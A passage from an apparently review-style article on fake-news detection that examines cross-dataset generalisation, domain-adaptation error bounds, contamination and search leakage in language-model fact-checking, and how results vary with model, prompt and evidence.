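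The labels in other datasets measure different qualities. Kuntur and colleagues list CREDBANK, which has five grades from "certainly inaccurate" to "certainly accurate", and PHEME, which has the labels "true", "false" and "unverified". To convert these to two classes, researchers must decide how much certainty is enough in CREDBANK and what to do with the unverified claims in PHEME.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues use LIAR-PLUS as their main evidence that such differences matter. They call it the hardest unseen dataset for nearly all models and attribute this partly to its six original grades. Their scores only partly support that description. LIAR-PLUS had the lowest or tied-lowest score in 4 of the 15 rows of results, which cover 12 methods, with language models counted twice, once with solved examples and once without. DeBERTa did slightly worse on Cidii than on LIAR-PLUS, and every language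 model did worst on either FakeVsSatire or Fakes.

LIAR-PLUS is also hard without any change of labels, as DeBERTa scored only 0.63 even when trained on it. Leaving LIAR-PLUS out of training lowered the score by 18 points, much less than the 53-point drop on Cidii, where the only labels were correct information and disinformation.

LIAR remains difficult even without its middle grades. Iceland cites earlier researchers who scored 62% on it with both BERT and RoBERTa after dividing its six grades into two groups of three. Without the middle two grades, BERT scored 63.0% and RoBERTa 67.4%. The experiments differed in other ways, but the small gains suggest that much of the difficulty comes from judging a short political statement without evidence. The satire in FakeVsSatire is a better example of the effect of labels.

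### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a mathematical limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from one dataset, the source, to another, the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of mistakes a detector makes on new examples from its training domain, so it is low for a detector with a high in-domain score.

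The divergence, d, measures how different the source and target datasets are in terms of the models that training chooses from. Any two of these models disagree with each other at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of models. The definition of d does not involve the labels.

The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family could achieve. It is small if some model could do well on both, even if training on the source alone would never produce that model.

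Unfamiliar subjects, names and dates mainly increase d, because the posts change while the meaning of the labels stays the same. Shortcuts keep the source error low and can also increase d. For example, a model that has learned "Sydney means true" and a model that checks claims would agree on most tweets about the hostage-taking but disagree on later tweets about the city, and d must be large enough to cover this change in how often they disagree. New kinds of falsehood also increase d, and they can increase λ if the model's inputs cannot support a rule that works for both old and new kinds. MUSE comes close to this case, because high text similarity indicates truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other.

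Conflicting labels increase λ directly. Suppose, as another invented example, that the same satirical articles make up 20% of each of two datasets, and that one dataset labels them real and the other fake. A model that reads only the article must give each satirical article the same label in both datasets, so it is wrong in one of them. Its error rates on the two datasets therefore add up to at least 0.20, and so λ is at least 0.20.

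Many transfer methods, such as domain-adversarial training, try to reduce d by learning features that look alike in both datasets. This cannot resolve conflicting labels. If two satirical articles have the same features but opposite labels, a detector that uses those features must get one of them wrong. Matching the features may even increase the error by removing clues about which labelling rule applies. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) contains a counterexample in which a model has matched features and a small source error but still fails on the target.

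The same paper proves that matching features also causes errors when the proportions of the labels differ. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, a detector must flag the same share of posts in each. Suppose 50% of posts are false in one dataset and 90% in the other. Flagging 50% causes at least 40 points of error in the second dataset, flagging 90% causes at least 40 points in the first, and flagging any share in between causes errors in both that add up to at least 40 points.

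In AVerImaTeC, the share of refuted claims was about 17 points higher in the training data than in the test data. If a detector's features had the same distribution in both sets, its training and test error rates in separating refuted claims from the rest would therefore add up to at least about 17 points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states more generally that when label proportions differ between two datasets, aligning the features more closely raises the minimum combined error.

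*UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models, notes that researchers usually assume λ is small and ignore it. Measuring λ usually requires some labelled data from the target, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, and developers facing a new dataset often have none. The divergence is also hard to measure because it requires finding the largest difference over all pairs of models, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out. For large neural networks, ½d can come close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

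Even an exact value for the right-hand side would not predict the size of a drop, because the error can be much lower than the upper bound. An observed drop, however, gives a minimum for ½d + λ. MUSE made errors on 10.0% of NewsCLIPpings pairs, 19.5% of VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs, and 48.8% of its true and miscaptioned pairs. Apart from sampling error, ½d + λ must therefore be at least about 9 points for the move from NewsCLIPpings to the first VERITE set and 39 for the move to the second. The bound does not separate the two terms, so it cannot show whether unfamiliar posts or conflicting labels contributed more to the drops.

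### What cross-dataset scores measure

Because of these causes, a cross-dataset test may measure the quirks of two datasets rather than a detector's ability. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that high scores on automatically generated pairs are weak evidence of progress, since six similarity scores are enough to achieve them. Low scores can also mislead. A detector that rejects all satirical stories does badly on FakeVsSatire, although many users would want it to reject them. Dell'Oglio and colleagues accept that some of the variation in their results comes from different definitions of truth.

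They nevertheless defend combining all the differences in one test, because a detector in real use encounters new topics, sources, formats and periods at the same time, and its developers need to know how well it performs under those conditions. They also consider inconsistent labels an unavoidable part of moving between datasets.

The defence is convincing for topics, sources, periods and shortcuts. Real platforms do not contain the traces that a re-pairing program leaves in NewsCLIPpings, so a detector that depends on them will fail there, and its failure on another dataset is a fair warning. The defence is weaker for labels, because a platform or newsroom can choose one policy on satire and half-truths and label its own test posts accordingly. Contradictions between the labels of ten research datasets therefore exaggerate the problem for such an organisation, though it would still face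 a mismatch if it bought a detector trained under someone else's policy.

Nobody has measured how much of the loss each cause produces. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues took out the satire datasets, they also removed about 800 training examples and left the other differences in place. MUSE's two results on VERITE come closest to isolating the effect of the kind of falsehood, but the miscaptioned pairs had circulated online, while the researchers had made the out-of-context pairs.

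Testing the effect of labels would require the same posts with two sets of labels. The Notre-Dame dataset has three sets of labels for its posts, including one from annotators who had background information and one from annotators who did not. Dell'Oglio and colleagues used only the first of these two. Training a detector on one of these two sets and testing it on the other would show how much accuracy it loses when only the labels change.

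## Whether language models verify claims or remember them

A language model can score well on an old dataset without checking anything, because it may have read about the events during training or its web search may find a published verdict on the claim. Either would make its scores look stable across datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for when their texts appeared, so they cannot rule out that the language models had already seen similar material. Their finding that Qwen3-32B far outperformed the trained detectors on unfamiliar data therefore needs testing on events that a model could not have read about.

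### GPT-4o with and without evidence

Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of check on samples from four datasets. GPT-4o judged each post first without search results and then with them. Only one of the datasets, XFacta, consists entirely of posts from after the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

| Dataset | Evidence | Accuracy | True posts accepted | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
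| VERITE | No | 80.1% | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| VERITE | Yes | 91.9% | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| Snopes and Reuters | No | 91.9% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| Snopes and Reuters | Yes | 96.7% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| NewsCLIPpings | No | 80.7% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| NewsCLIPpings | Yes | 89.5% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| XFacta | No | 70.5% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| XFacta | Yes | 89.5% | 98.0% | 81.0% |

Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 10 to 21 points higher on the older datasets than on XFacta. Giving it evidence added 19 points on XFacta and only 5 on the Snopes and Reuters collection. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model can handle the older datasets through memorisation alone.

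The gaps fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the datasets also differ in difficulty. XFacta's true posts match its false ones in topic and in how their images look, which removes clues that remain in other datasets. Small changes in set-up also affect the results a lot. On NewsCLIPpings, Lakara and colleagues measured 70.7% for GPT-4o without search and 90.2% when several copies of the model debated each pair. The first figure is ten points below the one here and level with XFacta.

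When given no evidence, GPT-4o caught 90% of the false posts in XFacta but accepted only half of the true ones, so it seems to reject posts it cannot confirm. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same accuracy on XFacta's development posts, 71.7%, but was more likely to accept posts: it accepted 78% of the true ones and caught 65% of the false ones. A model with no information about an event still gives an answer, and that answer depends on whether the model accepts or rejects posts by default.

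Even so, GPT-4o without evidence did better on XFacta than the four trained detectors, which scored between 52% and 57%. It could not have remembered these events, so memorisation does not fully explain its lead over detectors trained on other data.

### Knowledge cutoffs and contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or closely related material were in a model's training data. *TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) distinguishes degrees of contamination, from training on articles about the same themes to training on the test items and their labels. Fake news benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their claims concern public events that many websites discuss.

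*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) illustrates the problem using the claim that people made COVID-19 in a laboratory. Facebook was deleting posts with this claim as false in April 2020, but it allowed them again from May 2021, when more people had started to take the idea seriously. A model tested on the claim today has information from the later debate that no fact-checker could have had in April 2020.

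To measure how much a model relies on such knowledge, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC without evidence, then repeated the test with the names hidden. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the model accepted 13% of true claims instead of 42%, and rejected 94% of false claims instead of 85%. About two thirds of the claims were false, so the gain on false claims offset much of the loss on true ones.

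Some of the masked claims were impossible to judge. One claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19. The software mislabelled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked version said that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Qwen's confidence that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but a sensible reader might also have doubted the masked version.

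Lu and Setiawan tried to separate lost information from lost memory by running the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017 and predates 97.5% of the claims. It accepted more true claims after masking. However, GPT-2-XL was 60.6% accurate on the original claims, while always answering "false" would give 67.9%, so its results are weak evidence of what a more capable model loses when names are masked. The masking experiment does show that Qwen's correct "true" answers depended on knowing the particular people and places, but not whether Qwen remembered the outcomes or reasoned from background knowledge.

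The obvious remedy is to use only claims published after the cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 901 English claims that fact-checkers published from October to December 2025. Six models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim without searching the web. The researchers compared the facts in each article with those in the real one and flagged a claim as contaminated if three similarity measures all exceeded their thresholds. They then ran each model with web search, inside the DEFAME system, and scored the flagged claims and the rest separately.

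| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged claims | Macro-F1, other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% |

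A model can sometimes judge a new claim using older facts. In December 2025, fact-checkers examined the story that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This did happen, but in 2022. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject this claim if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

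Calling such claims contaminated is debatable. Working out that someone is too young for the Senate is good fact-checking, and the flagged claims may simply be easier. GPT-4o mini's training data ended about two years before the claims appeared, yet it had a higher share of flagged claims than GPT-5.2. The method therefore seems to detect useful background knowledge at least as much as memorised answers. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the drop in performance from flagged to other claims was small enough that it could be due to chance.

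On the 154 claims that no model had flagged under any measure, the best macro-F1 was 55.9%, from DeepSeek. Fact-checkers had refuted 68.2% of these claims, so always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than any of the six models with web search, though its macro-F1 would be only 27%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, reached 63.6%.

According to He and colleagues, earlier studies that simply compared claims from before and after a cutoff disagree. One found lower scores after the cutoff, another found no abrupt drop, and a third found a decline only for true claims.

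### TripleFact

Xu and Yan tried to build a test that contamination cannot inflate. It has three parts:

- **New stories by people.** Participants write true and false news stories. In the experiment the researchers wrote 100 of each themselves, in the style of PolitiFact. The model's F1 on these is h.
- **Live claims.** Every six hours for a week, a program collected posts on trending topics from X, and GPT-4o mini turned them into claims. The tested model judged each one with the help of ten web pages, and the labels came days later from fact-checkers. The score r is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of answers that cite at least three sources.
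- **Invented names.** Statements from LIAR2, an expanded version of LIAR, appear with fictional names, so that "Pfizer" becomes "VaxGen". The change in accuracy is b, which is negative if the model did better with the real names.

The final score averages the first two parts and uses the third as a correction:

score = (1 + b) × (h + r) / 2

For GPT-4o, h was 0.575, r was 0.733 and b was 0.030, which gives 0.674. Of the 17 models, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest at 0.788 and Llama-3.2-1B lowest at 0.258. Renaming changed accuracy by about four points or less for all but two models, so this test found little sign of memorisation. But no model got more than 34.2% of the renamed statements right, so even a model that relied on memory had little accuracy to lose.

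Xu and Yan then deliberately contaminated GPT-4o mini by fine-tuning it on material related to the tests. With the test items and labels at full strength, h rose from 0.40 to 0.52 and r from 0.62 to 0.85, while b fell from 0.03 to −0.18. The final score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, and stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 across all sixteen contaminated versions.

That stability comes from the correction, since the separate parts were clearly inflated. The formula doesn't guarantee that the penalty will match the inflation for another model or another kind of contamination. The live test is the stronger safeguard, because a model cannot have memorised last week's claims. However, Xu and Yan are not allowed to redistribute the posts from X, and nobody else can repeat the test for the same week.

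### What a web search can give away

Search can also leak the answer, most directly when a system finds the fact-check that supplied the label. According to Lu and Setiawan, earlier researchers found that the evidence in MultiFC, a collection of fact-checked claims, often came from the article that gave the verdict. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduces the dataset QuanTemp++, describes a stricter procedure that drops results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. Xiao and colleagues exclude only the sites they used to build a dataset, and this rule may not have covered Snopes when they tested on Snopes items.

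GPT-4o's scores with and without evidence suggest that this leak matters most in the two datasets built from published fact-checks, VERITE and the Snopes and Reuters collection, where evidence helped it catch more false posts. On XFacta, it caught fewer false posts with evidence, and the whole improvement came from accepting more true ones. If GPT-4o had mostly been finding published debunkings of XFacta's false posts, it should have caught more of them.

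XFacta's true posts come from four large news organisations, so other outlets have usually covered the same stories. A model can do well on XFacta by treating coverage as a sign of truth, but this would fail on the many true posts that no news outlet covers.

A second leak affects photographs that a program has paired with the wrong captions. A search can lead back to the news article that a NewsCLIPpings photograph came from, as E-FreeM2's fall to 56% without its trusted-site filter suggested. The method is sound, since fact-checkers should trace photographs to their sources, but its accuracy on this dataset is inflated because every photograph has such an article.

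The third leak is evidence published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan measured it by recovering publication dates for the pages that AVeriTeC supplies as evidence. They had Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims with up to five pieces of evidence each, first from any date and then only from pages they could date to before the claim.

| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier pages only | Accuracy, all pages |
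|---|---|---|---|
| With some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| Without any | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Without any evidence, the model scored 75.3%. Later pages account for up to 6.3 points overall, but for more than half the claims this figure compares having some evidence with having none. The 3.1-point difference in the first row is closer to the effect of hindsight, and Lu and Setiawan treat it as an upper limit because their method also discards pages with no recoverable date.

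The same comparison on QuanTemp++ showed almost no difference. Its developers had asked the search engine for pages published before each claim, and only 4.1% of the evidence was published after the claim. However, Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study in which search engines still returned pages from after the requested date.

### CommunityFact

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with and without search on 3,578 claims in five languages. The claims come from Community Notes written in 2025 that other users rated helpful. These notes are corrections that volunteers attach to posts on X. GPT-5.5 rewrote each post and note as short factual claims about politics or finance. A claim is false if the post made it and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports it. The tested claims are the most recent in each language and topic group, from a collection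 of 15,992.

The table gives macro-F1. In the last column, the models also received the links cited in the note.

| Model | Immediate answer | With reasoning | With web search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 54.8% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9% | 71.6% | 83.8% | 85.8% |

With search, each of the three models scored 10 to 21 points higher than its best result without it. GPT-5-nano's immediate answers were no better than always answering "true", which would score 38.6%. Without search, none of the ten models in the study matched the weakest of these three with search.

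These gains show how much search helps after a correction has appeared. The prompt did not limit searches by date or site, so a model could find the note itself or news reports that repeat it. Many of the true claims also paraphrase a note that other users had rated helpful, partly because its sources were good. Singh and colleagues accept that once a helpful note exists, verification is "in large part already done".

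Giving the models the note's links raised the scores of GPT-5-nano and Grok by less than two points each and did not help Gemini. Grok's ordinary searches already overlapped heavily with the websites the notes cited. Label errors also limit how high any system can score, since in an audit the researchers agreed with only 90.3% of the labels.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Looking up published verdicts is useful because false stories return for years, often with small changes, and a system that matches a new post to an old fact-check saves people from repeating the work. The walrus story, for example, came back three years after the event, and a reader who asked about it needed the right answer, whether it came from memory, a search or fresh reasoning. Tests that remove every published verdict may therefore understate how helpful a system is to users.

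When a claim is new, and a warning might do the most good, there is nothing to look up. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated this stage with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims and people checked them. The models received evidence published by three days before the event, by the day itself, or by three days after.

About 2,900 of the claims eventually proved true or false, and the rest stayed ambiguous. Evidence from three days before the event could settle only 694 claims, but by the day of the event it could settle 2,794. The number rose this quickly partly because the events came from the world section of Google News and o4-mini wrote the claims from the collected coverage. A local rumour could go unchecked for much longer.

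The right answer was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims when only the earliest evidence was available. At this stage, GPT-5.2 was correct on 80.7% of all claims and Llama-3.3-70B on 23.7%, because Llama kept labelling claims true or false without grounds. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% once the later evidence was available. Its training cutoff is August 2025, so it could not have memorised these events. The result shows that a model can judge new claims when relevant reporting exists.

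Comparable evidence on the newest models is scarce. Singh and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 on claims from 2025 without giving its cutoff, and the cutoff of Qwen3.5 is unknown. Testing a model on claims that certainly came after its training requires a published cutoff and a steady supply of new claims. *VeriTaS* (2026) is an attempt to supply the claims, starting with 25,000 from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages. The collection includes claims with images and video, and its developers add more every quarter. Each batch can test verification without memory only for models whose training ended before the batch appeared.

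## How training-free results vary with the model, the prompt and the evidence

Memorised events are one reason to doubt that training-free systems are stable on unfamiliar data. Another is that "stable" can mean at least four things: a system's median score stays the same across test designs, it scores about equally well on every dataset, its accuracy lasts as the news changes, or a post receives the same verdict whichever language model, prompt or search method a developer picks. The evidence for these four properties differs a great deal.

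### Steady medians and uneven scores

Zero-shot Qwen3-32B's median score barely changed across the test designs of Dell'Oglio and colleagues, since it had no training dataset to vary. The interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of a method's scores, separately measures how evenly the method scores across datasets.

| Method | In-domain | Cross-dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out |
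|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Zephyr-7B, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the cross-dataset test, Qwen3-32B's scores spread about twice as widely as DeBERTa's. DeBERTa's narrower spread is not a strength, because it scored poorly on almost every dataset. Random guessing would have almost no spread, since it would score about 0.50 on all ten datasets.

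Dell'Oglio and colleagues write that the language models' ranges are larger than those of cross-domain detectors and "markedly more stable" than those of fine-tuned transformers. The first claim contradicts their own figures, in which MERMAID, their only cross-domain detector, had a wider range than the language models in 11 of 12 comparisons. The second claim is wrong if "more stable" means narrower, because every language model had a wider range than DeBERTa and BERT in the cross-dataset test. If "more stable" means that the range changes less between designs, the claim is true of the zero-shot models, but those models were judging largely the same texts each time.

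A better check on Qwen3-32B is to compare each score with the share of texts in the dataset's larger class. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Qwen3-32B beat that baseline by 34 points on Cidii and by more than 30 on Celebrity and Infodemic, but by only four on Fakes and two on LIAR-PLUS. On FakeVsSatire it fell six points below the baseline. DeBERTa also did poorly on Fakes and LIAR-PLUS when it trained on them, so some of the unevenness comes from the datasets. Still, a developer who knew only the median of 0.77 would not expect Qwen3-32B to barely beat the baseline, or fall below it, on three of the ten datasets.

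### Steadiness over time

Xiao and colleagues conclude that their XFacta system stays accurate on newer material, but their main evidence, the Snopes test, mostly covers the same months as XFacta. They also ran the system on 500 posts from June and July 2025. It labelled 265 fake and 235 real, but they report no accuracy for these posts.

The language model can also change while the rest of a system stays the same. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims from PolitiFact and warn that their results may change as vendors update the models. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* cites research suggesting that fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot on X, may improve over time. After such a change, an old score no longer describes the system people use. A proper test would run one fixed model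 version on successive batches of new claims, such as the quarterly ones from VeriTaS.

### One pipeline with six models

Xiao and colleagues ran the same searches and reasoning steps with six models on the XFacta test posts.

| Model | Accuracy | True posts accepted | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.0% | 84.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-VL, 72 billion parameters | 81.0% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
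| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.9% | 83.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-VL, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 80.9% | 48.5% |

Changing only the model moved accuracy by almost 24 points. The smallest model was still about eight points more accurate than HAMMER, the best of the four trained detectors, but like all four it missed more than half of the false posts. A newsroom that chose a small model to save money or protect privacy would get much lower accuracy than the pipeline's headline figure.

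Part of GPT-4o's lead may come from the pipeline's design. Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of reasoning on their 240 development posts. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model explains its reasoning along with its verdict. In a prompt ensemble, the model answers several wordings of the question and merges its answers. Self-consistency repeats one prompt and takes a majority vote. Multi-step reasoning makes a separate call to the model for each type of evidence and combines the results.

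| Reasoning method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 83.8% | 54.8% |
| Prompt ensemble | 90.0% | 85.4% | 67.1% |
| Self-consistency | 88.3% | 86.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step | 91.3% | 81.3% | 62.1% |

The comparison of six models used only multi-step reasoning, which was the best method for GPT-4o and the worst for Gemini. Gemini might have closed some of the gap with self-consistency. The method mattered little for GPT-4o, whose best and worst scores differ by about seven posts, but it changed the small Qwen model's score by 12 points. Xiao and colleagues infer that stronger models depend less on the reasoning method. These figures fit that inference, but they come from only three models.

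With multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o caught 90.8% of false posts, compared with 78.3% with chain of thought, but it accepted fewer true ones (91.7% instead of 98.3%). Some of the newly rejected posts came from reputable outlets that had illustrated a true story with a picture of another event. Xiao and colleagues label such posts real because nobody meant to mislead, but they consider the model's strictness beneficial.

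### Three open models on NewsCLIPpings

The range is even wider on NewsCLIPpings, where E-FreeM2 reached 90.0% without task training. On the same dataset, Tah and colleagues used open models to build an untrained pipeline as a first stage of their HybridNet detector. The model compares the photograph with its caption, then with a picture found by searching for the caption, and then compares the caption with text from the web. Given a final prompt, it combines the three analyses into one verdict.

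| Step | Gemma 3 | InternVL-3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 68.7% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Photograph and retrieved picture | 73.8% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Caption and retrieved text | 59.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| Combined verdict | 58.2% | 58.7% | 52.3% |

For all three models, the combined verdict was far less accurate than the comparison of the two pictures alone. Gemma's accuracy was 15.6 percentage points lower, so in at least 15.6% of all pairs its picture comparison must have been right and its combined verdict wrong. If the errors in Gemma's three comparisons had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 75% of the time.

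Tah and colleagues explain that the models analyse each part well but combine the analyses poorly, and often hallucinate a verdict when the context is long and varied. In the table, each combined score is within 1.5 points of the score for comparing the caption with retrieved text, the weakest of the three comparisons. The models may have based their verdicts mainly on that comparison, although the final prompt told them to give the pictures more weight.

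The scoring rule for the text comparison also suited the dataset badly. Under the prompt, a perfect match of people, actions, time and context scored 1, different or loosely related facts scored 0, and a claim debunked by a reputable fact-checker scored −1. Web searches often return loosely related pages even for true captions, which would score 0. A score of −1 should almost never occur, since no fact-checker examines pairs generated by a program.

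The pipeline also differs from E-FreeM2 in its searches and source filter, so the 32-point gap between Gemma and E-FreeM2 does not measure the effect of the model alone. The gap does show that the label "training-free" is a poor guide to accuracy. Tah and colleagues abandoned the prompted verdict and trained a small classifier to weigh the three analyses.

### The Athens embassy photograph

Tah and colleagues give an example in which models reach different verdicts on a correctly matched photograph and caption from NewsCLIPpings. The photograph shows a wrecked building, and the caption cites the ambassador as saying that the Cypriot embassy in Athens took the full impact of a blast. Each model received the same evidence from the web, a similar picture and five lines of text. Two of the lines carried a headline about an explosion damaging buildings in Athens, one of them from the Guardian,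 and a third mentioned damage to the Cypriot embassy. The other two were a headline about a barn fire in Maryland and text from a spam page.

**Gemma 3** correctly answered "real". It could not confirm from the photograph that the building was an embassy, but it found the destruction consistent with the caption. It then recognised the same building and signs in the second picture. In the text, it accepted the Guardian headline and the line about the embassy but dismissed the other three items as unrelated, although one of them repeated the Guardian headline. That mistake did not change the answer, because Gemma gave most weight to the matching pictures.

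Qwen2.5-VL answered "fake". It wrongly counted the caption's neutral tone as a mismatch with a scene of destruction, although news captions are usually neutral. It also counted it as a mismatch that the ambassador was not visible, although the caption only cites him. It rated the two pictures as consistent, but in the text it accepted only the line about the embassy and rejected both Athens headlines. In the final step it gave the supposed mismatches and the weak web evidence more weight than the pictures, contrary to its instructions.

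InternVL also answered "fake", although all three of its comparisons favoured "real". It classed the photograph as supporting the caption, the pictures as matching, and three of the five lines as agreeing with the claim. The error came in its final reasoning, which rejected the pair for having no credible sources, despite the Guardian headline.

The models also gave the web evidence scores of 20.0, 0.2 and 0.0 respectively, on a scale that the supplement does not define. Tah and colleagues attribute Gemma's correct answer to better world knowledge and more careful weighing of evidence. One example is not enough to show this, and across the dataset Gemma's combined verdicts were no better than InternVL's.

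### What a search reveals and hides

Even before any search, some models are biased toward judging posts false and others toward judging them true. GPT-4o tends to reject XFacta posts that it cannot confirm and Gemini 2.0 Flash tends to accept them, although their overall accuracy is almost the same. If both kept their error rates from XFacta's development posts, then on a platform with 100 false posts in every 10,000, GPT-4o would catch about 91 of the false posts and wrongly flag about 4,900 true ones. Gemini would catch 65 and wrongly flag about 2,100.

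Xiao and colleagues then added one kind of evidence at a time. The table shows accuracy for three models and, for GPT-4o, the results on true and false posts.

| Evidence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL, 7 billion | GPT-4o, true posts accepted | GPT-4o, false posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 71.7% | 60.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| Text found with the caption | 87.1% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 97.5% | 76.7% |
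| Pictures found with the caption | 81.7% | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.5% |
| Text found with the image | 77.9% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Text found with the model's own queries | 77.5% | 77.7% | 56.1% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Pictures found with the model's own queries | 69.2% | 71.9% | 55.8% | 51.7% | 86.7% |
| News found with the caption, DuckDuckGo | 84.2% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% | 88.3% |

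The paper concludes that every type of evidence improved accuracy and that DuckDuckGo gave worse evidence than Google. Neither conclusion holds for the small Qwen model. Five of the eight search methods tested lowered its accuracy, and its best score came from DuckDuckGo's news search. With 240 posts, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to assume that evidence chosen for a strong model will help a weak one.

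Giving GPT-4o text found by searching with the caption nearly doubled the share of true posts it accepted, but also made it miss more false posts, particularly those with out-of-context images. It caught 93.8% of posts with out-of-context images without evidence and 77.1% with this text, while its average confidence on those posts rose from 77 to 84 out of 100. If a caption describes a real flood but the photograph shows a different one, the search finds many accurate reports of the flood in the caption, but they don't show where the photograph came from. The model then treats support for the text as support for the whole post.

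Results were worse when the model wrote its own queries. Most of the queries only reworded the caption, and those that checked for a problem often checked for the wrong one. With the text these queries found, GPT-4o detected only 60.4% of the out-of-context posts, at an average confidence of 88.7.

Xiao and colleagues prefer reverse image search for detecting out-of-context images, mainly because of individual cases they read. It caught 83.3% of the 48 out-of-context posts, one fewer than searching for pictures with the caption. Their final system combines reverse image search with a search for text using the caption. Even with both, GPT-4o caught only 78.3% of false posts when it reasoned about everything at once, and in one example its reasoning left out the evidence about the image. Multi-step reasoning helped because the model had to consider each source separately.

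An error by Grok fits the same pattern. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing its own articles on them. Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning ambulances for a real image of an arson attack in London. The attack was real, so news reports about it could not show that the image was fake.

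The effect of web search also varies between vendors. DeVerna and colleagues asked models to rate PolitiFact claims on the site's six-point scale. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had macro-F1 scores 0.50 and 0.35 higher than the ordinary versions, while Gemini models did worse with search. GPT-4o's search version cited a web page for 64% of claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 14 of more than 6,000. Much of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding PolitiFact's published verdict, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

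The same study raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 to 0.90 by supplying summaries of PolitiFact articles instead of open search results. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that lack of access to the right information limits these models more than their reasoning does. However, each summary stated PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its verdict.

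### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Dell'Oglio and colleagues tried three instructions of increasing length. The longest, which defines real news as accurate, verifiable and objectively presented, worked best for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The shortest, which only asks for a label, worked best for zero-shot Zephyr-7B. Using one wording for all models would therefore have favoured some of them.

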